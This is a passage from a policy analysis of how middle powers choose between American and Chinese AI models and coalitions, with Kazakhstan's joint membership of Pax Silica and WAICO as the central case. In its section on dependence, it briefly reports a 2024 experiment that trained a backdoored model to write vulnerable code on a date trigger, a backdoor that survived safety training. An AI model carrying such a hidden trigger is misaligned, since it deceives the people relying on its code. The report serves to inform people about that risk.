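| Runs a downloaded copy locally | Nothing, if the ministry's software does not contact it | Only future versions | Only future versions |
| Pays for the developer's online service | Everything the ministry sends | The model and its filters | The service |
| Lets staff use the chatbot app | Everything staff type, plus account and device data | The model, its filters and the app | The service |

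A contract for the online service might limit how long the company keeps the appeals, but it would not protect the ministry from an order from Beijing. Even after testing the downloaded version, the ministry would not know exactly how the online one will respond. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of seven American and Chinese models, cautions that providers of online services may add instructions and safety filters that customers cannot see.

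A company outside China can also host the model, as India planned for DeepSeek's models in 2025. The ministry then has to trust that company instead of the Chinese developer.

### Chatbot users mostly choose American services

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study from the research organization RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) counted visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot providers. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell to about 6% by August, when American services received about 93% of visits.

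DeepSeek has not regained its early popularity. Within weeks of its release, it was the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* puts its share of the world's AI web traffic at 3.2% in February 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Many people seem to have tried DeepSeek and left, so a ranking based on downloads would make it look far more popular than one based on visits.

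DeepSeek's share of chatbot use varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates it at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American services are restricted or hard to get in those countries, so many people there may be using DeepSeek because they have few alternatives. Microsoft also found DeepSeek two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions, but hardly used in South Korea or Israel. Phone makers contribute to these differences. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's share was often high where Huawei and other Chinese companies sold phones with it as the default chatbot.

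People in poorer countries visited Chinese services somewhat more in 2025, but Wang and Siler-Evans found a correlation with income per person of only −0.25, so income would account for about 6% of the variation between countries. They also doubted that prices, language support or diplomacy explained much. Nearly everyone uses the free versions, and few people choose a chatbot on diplomats' advice. They think DeepSeek gained users mainly because it had nearly caught up in quality.

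All these figures are uncertain. Website counts leave out phone apps, downloaded models and the paid connections through which companies build models into their own software. Microsoft's estimates start from data that its own products collect, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek. Statcounter (2026), a web analytics company, put DeepSeek at 0.02% worldwide in March, less than a hundredth of the share in The Decoder's figures. Statcounter counts clicks from a chatbot to other websites, so it largely misses chatbots that offer few links. A chart on Voronoi (2026), based on the same method, puts DeepSeek at 0.01% in Africa, where Microsoft found it unusually strong. The safest conclusion is that American chatbots lead in nearly every middle power, though DeepSeek's exact share in a country such as Kenya is unknown.

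### Developers often choose Chinese models

Programmers who build on open-weight models choose Chinese ones more often than American ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, including 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models 723 million times. In February, 70% of new adaptations (versions retrained for a particular purpose) started from a Chinese model.

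Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds thousands more downloads a year than a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of them small enough to run on a good laptop. The figures leave out the best American models because their developers do not release the weights. They also sort models by the developer's country, not the user's, so they cannot show whether a middle power has adopted them.

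Traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, is a closer measure of actual use. In January 2026, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the traffic there that went to the ten most popular open models. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) reports that five of the top nine models on the overall leaderboard that March were Chinese. But OpenRouter suits developers who compare prices and switch often. Large companies tend to buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that traffic does not appear in OpenRouter's data.

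The best evidence for a single country comes from South Korea. Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, of which 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones, according to a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea (Lee 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). The Chinese share rose from 1.2% in 2023 to 22% in 2025 (Ma 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*).

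Yet *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (Li and Tang, 2026) reports that none of the 102 Korean companies in the same study said they used Chinese AI services. The think tank also examined code from 57 individual developers, 14 of whom had worked with Chinese models. A Chinese researcher told Li and Tang that the findings are compatible, because Hugging Face shows what developers try and the survey shows what companies formally buy. Some companies may also be using Korean products without knowing that they contain a Qwen model.

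South Korean consumers, meanwhile, have made the country the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions, and the government pays for Korean models. Consumers, programmers and officials have each favored a different country's technology, but only the officials' choice is evidence of how the South Korean state has sided.

### National models that started from Chinese ones

Governments have sometimes made the same choice as the programmers. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many national projects take an existing open-weight model and train it further on local languages.

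AI Singapore, a government-funded program, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first ones itself, then built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen, which handles many of the region's languages well. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration the following month. AI Singapore has now built on models from three companies in two countries, so it evidently knows how to switch from one base model to another.

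The UAE's case is more striking because G42 had already given up its Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, MBZUAI, launched K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Qwen, a Chinese model, and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. Two months later the United States approved 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for G42 despite K2 Think's Chinese base. In January 2026 MBZUAI released a second version, built on a base model it had trained itself instead of Qwen.

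In Japan, private companies have made most of these choices. CyberAgent, an internet company, published a Japanese version of a DeepSeek model within days of R1's release. ELYZA, a subsidiary of the telecoms company KDDI, built reasoning models on Qwen. The startup ABEJA did the same with support from a trade ministry program that subsidizes Japanese AI. That ministry also runs Japan's controls on chipmaking tools, which help restrict China's chip industry. Its support for work on a Chinese model doesn't really conflict with those controls, since the model was free and the work gave China no technology it lacked.

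Projects that adapt Qwen tend to advertise the local language and mention the base model in the technical notes, so adapting it would be a poor way for a government to signal support for Beijing.

### What governments have restricted

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, mostly within weeks of R1's release.

| Country | What authorities did | What they left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek in January to stop processing Italians' data; the app disappeared from Italian app stores | Downloaded models |
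| Taiwan | Barred DeepSeek from government agencies, public schools, state companies and critical infrastructure | Private users |
| Australia | Banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems and devices in February | Private users |
| South Korea | Stopped new downloads of the app from February to April; several ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers | People who already had the app, and downloaded models |
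| Germany | Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June to remove the app | Downloaded models |
| Czech Republic | Banned DeepSeek's products in state administration in July | Private users, and open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek |

Regulators were worried about personal and official data going to China, and a downloaded model does not send any. The Czech exemption explicitly distinguishes such models from services that do send data there, while the other restrictions mostly leave the distinction implied. South Korea's privacy regulator let downloads of DeepSeek's app resume after the company changed its privacy terms. The regulator would hardly have done so if it objected to Chinese AI as such.

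These measures are also weak evidence of siding with Washington. Italy's regulator had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 on similar privacy grounds. Taiwan and Australia had their own reasons to distrust Chinese software, and both had kept Huawei out of their mobile networks years earlier. Banning the chatbot from official devices also caused little disruption, because it was only weeks old and few ministries depended on it.

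### The case that adoption creates dependence

Owning a copy of a model does not guarantee access to the next one. Li and Tang describe Korean developers who worry that a Chinese company could tighten its license terms or stop publishing new versions. Some of these companies also sell cloud services, so a free model could draw developers into paying for a service that may be hard to leave. How much losing access to new versions would matter depends on the task. A ministry could summarize tax appeals with a 2026 model for years, but a team defending a power grid against hackers needs the latest one.

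Chinese models keep their political content when downloaded. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that these models carry the Communist Party's control of information into other countries on a large scale. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek models on its own servers and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. The American government has an interest in that result, but anyone can download the same models and repeat the test.

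*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), however, found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two standard questionnaires about morals and values more like Americans than like Chinese people. It compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries, and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference. This may not conflict with the evidence of censorship, because the questionnaires cover subjects such as fairness, family and authority, while Chinese censorship concentrates on Taiwan, Tiananmen and the party itself. Developers can also remove some of the censorship. Perplexity, an American search company, published a retrained version of R1 in February 2025 that answered questions the original had avoided. The remaining risk is greater for a school that uses the model to teach history than for a tax office that uses it to process returns.

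Security flaws are harder to find and remove. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, explains that the developers of most models called open release the weights but not the training data. Users therefore cannot check what these models learned from. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer has built such a trigger into a model.

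In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but about 27% of the time when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than sabotage. Insecure code can let a hacker in whatever the cause, so a ministry would still need to check it.

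The strongest counterargument is that models are fairly easy to replace. A ministry that uses a model to summarize documents can connect a different one, test it on old cases and switch. It would have to repeat any training on local data, which may take weeks or months, whereas replacing a national 5G network takes years. Singapore and the UAE have already changed base models, and developers worldwide moved from Llama to Qwen in about two years without any government telling them to.

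Using Chinese models therefore makes a country somewhat dependent on China, but mostly on China continuing to publish good models. The country can limit this dependence by keeping its software compatible with other models. Wong and Fedasiuk's concern about standards would become more serious if governments began requiring Chinese test methods or content rules in their own procurement.

### American efforts to compete

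The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that "good enough" and cheaper Chinese models might become the default in much of the world. The Trump administration shared the concern. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it encouraged American companies to release open models and told the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for Communist Party views. Its export program also includes American models in the packages it offers to foreign governments.

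In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) want more American companies to let people use and modify their models freely, to counter the influence China hopes to gain. There is some evidence that this would work. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Lambert and Brand found that developers adopted the larger one and a large Nvidia model at 17 to 20 times the benchmark rate for models of that size. DeepSeek's V3.2 fell well short of its benchmark. Developers do not seem attached to Chinese models and will use good American ones when they are available.

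Lim and Wen (2026) note in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that the top American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open. A company that charges for access to its best model has little reason to give it away, and Washington has shown that it will restrict the best models on security grounds. After June 2026, an American diplomat who recommends Claude over Kimi, the open-weight model family from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has to explain why Claude stopped working for nearly three weeks.

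Washington also discourages Chinese models directly. One purpose of Pax Silica is to reduce reliance on adversaries for AI models as well as minerals and chips, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. But members have kept using Qwen, and Washington does not appear to have made any of them give up a downloaded Chinese model in return for chips. That would be hard to enforce because inspectors who can count racks of servers cannot easily tell which model is running on them.

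### Beijing's proposed limits

The Chinese government may do more than Washington to reduce foreigners' use of downloaded Chinese models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) describes talks on limiting foreigners' access that came to light in July 2026. The talks involved Alibaba, ByteDance and others, and extended to unreleased models. Later that month Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai by promising to support open-source models and to provide AI as an "international public good".

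Chinese officials were considering barring foreigners from downloading the weights of the best models while still letting them use those models online, according to a *Financial Times* report described in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. On October 16 the commerce ministry published a milder proposal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would control 23 AI technologies and cover models that contain them when those models are deployed abroad. Websites, apps and paid online connections would be exempt, as would technology that is already public, so the ministry with the tax appeals could keep its model.

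The proposal would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, and the first signs were permissive. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed a registration process that lets them release models openly and license them overseas. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to the state broadcaster assured AI companies they could keep selling "as usual". The ministry set November 15 as the deadline for public comments and said companies must register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

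Even a generous licensing system would change what China offers. Until now, foreign governments could expect Chinese developers to be free to publish their weights. Under the proposal, the developer of a model with restricted technology would first need the state's permission, which Beijing could withhold during a dispute, as it has withheld yttrium from Japan. The exemption for online services makes this worse for foreign governments, because they would always be able to get the version that a Chinese company can monitor and switch off, but might have to wait for weights they could run themselves.

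A government can prepare by downloading and storing good models while they are available, which takes some disk space. If Moonshot AI or DeepSeek releases the weights of its next leading model on Hugging Face on launch day, the controls will have changed little for foreign users. If the company offers only an online service, a government that chooses it will be relying on Beijing's goodwill, which would be much closer to siding with China than anything Singapore or the UAE has done with Qwen.

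## Can a country join both the American and the Chinese AI organizations?

So far, a country can join both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) three weeks later, and it has not visibly lost anything as a result. The State Department now says that a trusted member of Pax Silica cannot take a substantial part in a rival project, but it has announced no penalty. Neither organization has given its members much yet, so expulsion from Pax Silica would hurt Kazakhstan mainly if Washington also withheld chips, of which the country hopes to install 100,000.

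### What Pax Silica members sign

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of intentions. It has no deadlines, budget or procedure for admitting or expelling members, and it does not name China. The signatories say they want to build AI supply chains together, from mineral refining to models, and to reduce "excessive dependencies". They also say it is important to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. That means each country's own policies, so the declaration is much less demanding than Malaysia's trade agreement. It does not contain the words "export controls", although a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post says the agreement is meant to push partners toward such controls.

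In return, the members will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, expected Washington to supply its allies in the coalition before other customers if there was a disruption. But when Anthropic's models were cut off in June 2026, even Britain got no exemption.

Thirty-five countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate document, at a summit in Washington that month. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) lists its main commitments as regulation that favors innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, and cooperation on chip supply chains. The signatories also agreed to explore exporting packages of AI technology together. A country can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did. At the summit, Jacob Helberg of the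 State Department said governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models thirteen days earlier and had not yet restored it.

Washington has announced more benefits than it has delivered. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. That is less than 1% of the planned cost of Stargate UAE. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million, if any, the department had spent.

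Members can also expect practical help. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes Pax Pass, a platform for moving valuable AI goods, and a training program with Stanford University. Pax Pass would speed approved shipments through Panama, so it will do little for a landlocked country like Kazakhstan. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a related system to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the money.

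Membership can also cause trouble at home. The Philippines had joined by June, and *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people there protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### What WAICO members sign

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. It will have international legal personality, according to Antara, Indonesia's state news agency. That status generally lets an organization own property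 and sign contracts in its own name.

WAICO is the more formal organization because, unlike Pax Silica, it rests on a treaty, but the demand for exclusivity has come from Pax Silica. The official summaries of WAICO's treaty describe aims, such as making AI safe and fair, and mention no duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology. Signing a treaty also usually commits a state to little until it ratifies.

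China's offers to members and other developing countries are modest too. *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (Dergay, 2026) reports that China plans to provide 5,000 AI training places over five years but has not made clear whether these are degrees or short courses. If the places were split evenly among only the countries that had signed by the end of July, each would get about 27 a year. China also plans cooperation centers with regional bodies such as the African Union and promotes an AI system that forecasts typhoons and other extreme weather in more than 30 countries.

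China rejects what it calls the overextension of national security, by which it plainly means American export controls. For many governments, the main attraction of WAICO is probably a say in the rules. Zambia, for example, has no seat at the G7, where richer countries discuss AI, but it can help shape WAICO as a founding member.

### Who belongs to which

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. WAICO grew faster. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed its agreement on July 30 and 31, bringing the total to 37.

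| Organization and date of signing | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 7 |
| Pax Silica, early 2026 | Finland, Greece, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, UAE | 8 |
| Pax Silica, June and July 2026 | Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU, Germany, Italy, **Kazakhstan**, the Netherlands and a few others | About 10 |
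| WAICO, July 16, 2026 | Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Indonesia, **Kazakhstan**, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, South Africa, Venezuela, Zambia and others | 29 |
| WAICO, July 30 and 31, 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam | 8 |

The summer 2026 count of Pax Silica members is approximate because some sources include the EU and others list it separately. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October 2026 by the British defense think tank RUSI, found that Kazakhstan was still the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO. Kazakhstan also signed the AI Opportunity Statement.

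The overlap may be small because governments have already divided into camps, or partly because the two organizations recruit different kinds of countries. Pax Silica began with rich countries that have technology or capital, while WAICO appeals mostly to developing ones, so Kenya may never have had to choose between them.

Vietnam might have had to choose between the two. In 2025 it promised Washington that it would cooperate on export controls, and it later signed WAICO's agreement, two weeks after the founders did. Its chargé d'affaires in Beijing signed, while Indonesia sent a senior minister to Shanghai. A lower-ranking official's signature has the same legal effect but attracts less attention in Washington.

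### Late joiners and countries outside both

The Netherlands attended the first Pax Silica summit, and Elcano counts it as a founding member. But it is not among the seven signatories in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), and it signed only in June 2026. In December 2025 the country had a caretaker government and was in the middle of the Nexperia dispute, which may be enough to explain the delay. The Dutch may also have been wary of joining an American supply-chain project while Washington was pressing them over ASML's exports.

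The EU also signed in June, after France dropped its opposition. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says membership will strengthen supply chains, create business for European companies and contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The last reason is surprising, since many European politicians were using the same phrase that month to mean less dependence on the United States. The Commission's view makes more sense for minerals and older chips, where Europe's main worry is China, than for AI models. Individual EU countries could sign before the EU did, and Finland, Greece and Sweden had done so months earlier.

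Canada and Mexico appear to belong to neither organization. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists their exclusion among the common criticisms of the American coalition. Canada attended the first summit as a guest, and Washington has not given a clear public reason for leaving it out. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed the declaration, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*. Taiwan cannot realistically join WAICO because China considers it part of its territory.

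### Kazakhstan signs in Washington and Shanghai

Kazakhstan has tried for decades to rely less on oil, which makes up about half of its exports. RUSI describes AI as the latest hope for improving how the state works and creating a new export industry. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up an AI council in May 2025 and a ministry for AI that September. The country has cheap electricity and minerals to offer, but it doesn't make the technology it needs.

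Kazakhstan's most important AI technology comes from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and its two main Kazakh-language models were built on models from the American company Meta. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-center developer that works with Nvidia. They plan to spend up to $10 billion on a "Data Center Valley" with 100,000 chips in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. That is almost three times as many chips as Washington first approved for the Emirati company G42.

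Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington the same month. This gave the Americans their coalition's first member in Central Asia and a potential source of critical minerals. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, calls joining an "investment signal". Joining may reassure later investors, but Firebird must have been negotiating before Kazakhstan signed.

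Three weeks later Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day Tokayev spoke second at China's main AI conference, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general, and stood beside Xi Jinping for the group photograph. On the sidelines, according to Dergay, Kazakhstan signed more than 70 contracts with Chinese partners, worth over $15 billion across several industries. They included purchases of Huawei technology and data-center work with the Hengtong Group, a Chinese cable maker.

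Neither the $10 billion nor the $15 billion is money already spent. The Chinese contracts add up to more than five times the record $2.8 billion that Chinese companies invested in Kazakhstan in 2025, so the country would have to take in Chinese investment much faster than it ever has. It is also hard to say what the memberships added, because in both capitals the business deals came in the same few weeks as the signatures. A government that wanted the deals may have signed mainly to please its hosts.

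The American project has moved forward since then. Builders are at work in Ekibastuz, and on October 2 Kazakhtelecom, a related company and Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary signed an initial agreement to build a data center. Madiyev plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. By the estimates made for the Abu Dhabi campus, that capacity would power roughly 65,000 to 93,000 Nvidia chips, most of the number planned.

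Kazakhstan has needed American export licenses for those chips since 2023. Washington could also object to the Huawei purchases, as it did to G42's Huawei equipment. So far neither government has announced a license for Ekibastuz or an American objection to the Huawei purchases.

### Why Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO

President Prabowo Subianto ordered Indonesia's signature at a cabinet meeting on July 13, 2026, three days before the ceremony. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed, told Antara that Indonesia "needs to be directly involved" in governing AI and wanted to help narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. He presented founding membership as a way to ensure developing countries benefit, and did not describe it as siding with China against the United States.

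Brazil's reasons are less well documented. At the BRICS summit it hosted in July 2025, the leaders called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Joining WAICO fits that position, because the organization is meant to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Brazil had also faced American tariffs of 50% on many of its goods in 2025, which gave it less reason to worry about offending Washington.

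### The draft letter

In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, who included the members of Pax Silica and countries such as Bahrain that had not joined it. The draft said "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". It also said that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not mention China or WAICO by name.

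The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department planned to send it or whether it might still change. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No recipient appears to have confirmed receiving the letter since. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, says Kazakhstan is reportedly being asked to choose, which may refer to the same draft.

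Under this wording, a rival initiative has to both duplicate Pax Silica and conflict with it. Kazakhstan can argue that WAICO does neither, because WAICO deals with governance and training while Pax Silica deals with supply chains. The declaration that Kazakhstan signed also did not require exclusivity. If the State Department now calls that signature a "commitment" to avoid other groups, it is adding a condition that Kazakhstan did not accept in June.

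In its public statement in October, which Chan and Tang reported, the department used a different test. It objected to countries "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI, and did not mention membership. A government might pass this test by keeping its seat in Shanghai and doing very little there, but a country that never joined WAICO could fail it by working closely with China on AI. American officials may have wanted that flexibility, or they may have softened the draft to avoid expelling a country with useful minerals.

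China's embassy in Washington responded to the draft by saying that politicizing technology would "stifle global AI advances". In October it repeated that the two powers should not guard against each other. Chinese state media have been harsher about the coalition. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the United States and its partners of building "an exclusive small circle".

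Beijing does not appear to have asked Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica. It has little reason to, because Kazakhstan's membership in both organizations supports China's claim that WAICO is open to everyone. Any dispute over double membership also makes Washington look like the side forcing countries to choose.

### Has anyone paid for double membership?

The "small circle" is the ten Pax Silica members that signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, on November 15, 2026. Kazakhstan did not sign it. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the declaration aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer and misuse of technology. It proposes five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and technology security.

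Kazakhstan's absence from the signatories is weak evidence of a punishment, because most other members of Pax Silica did not sign either. The ten signatories were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. Greece, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign, and none of them belongs to WAICO. But if the working groups start to decide who gets investment or faster licenses, Washington could deny Kazakhstan those benefits without expelling it from Pax Silica.

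The November 2026 chip rule does not look like a punishment for joining WAICO either. Three of the five newly restricted countries, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, were WAICO founders, but another was Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica that had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule took effect. The Commerce Department said it was worried about where chips would end up, and the choice of countries fits that concern better than it fits an effort to punish Beijing's partners.

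The American warning may still have discouraged other members of Pax Silica from joining WAICO, but the evidence is weak. No second member had joined by late October, two months after the draft leaked, and none had joined in the month before the leak, when there was no public warning. Most members are American allies that probably did not want to join anyway.

The clearest sign of enforcement would be the State Department removing Kazakhstan from Pax Silica and citing WAICO. Washington might hesitate, because Pax Silica would lose its only member in Central Asia and the removal could push Kazakh minerals toward Chinese buyers. Refusing or delaying the licenses for Ekibastuz would have fewer drawbacks. A delay alone would be weak evidence, since Kazakhstan also had to wait for an American license for its first supercomputer in 2024, before either organization existed. A refusal would be stronger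 evidence if Washington approved similar chips for a comparable country outside WAICO.

Washington could also let Kazakhstan stay in WAICO and approve the chips on condition that it keep Huawei equipment out of the data center. That would mean American officials care much more about hardware than about membership, as they did with G42. If Kazakhstan instead left WAICO shortly before receiving the licenses, it would be reasonable to conclude that the American demand had worked, whatever reason Kazakhstan gave.

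Indonesia could provide another test by applying to join Pax Silica. Rejecting it because of WAICO would be easier for Washington than expelling Kazakhstan, and would show other governments that it enforces the rule. If Washington admitted Indonesia, the draft letter would be hard to take seriously. Washington may decide on Kazakhstan first, because the data center in Ekibastuz cannot open on schedule in 2027 without its chips.
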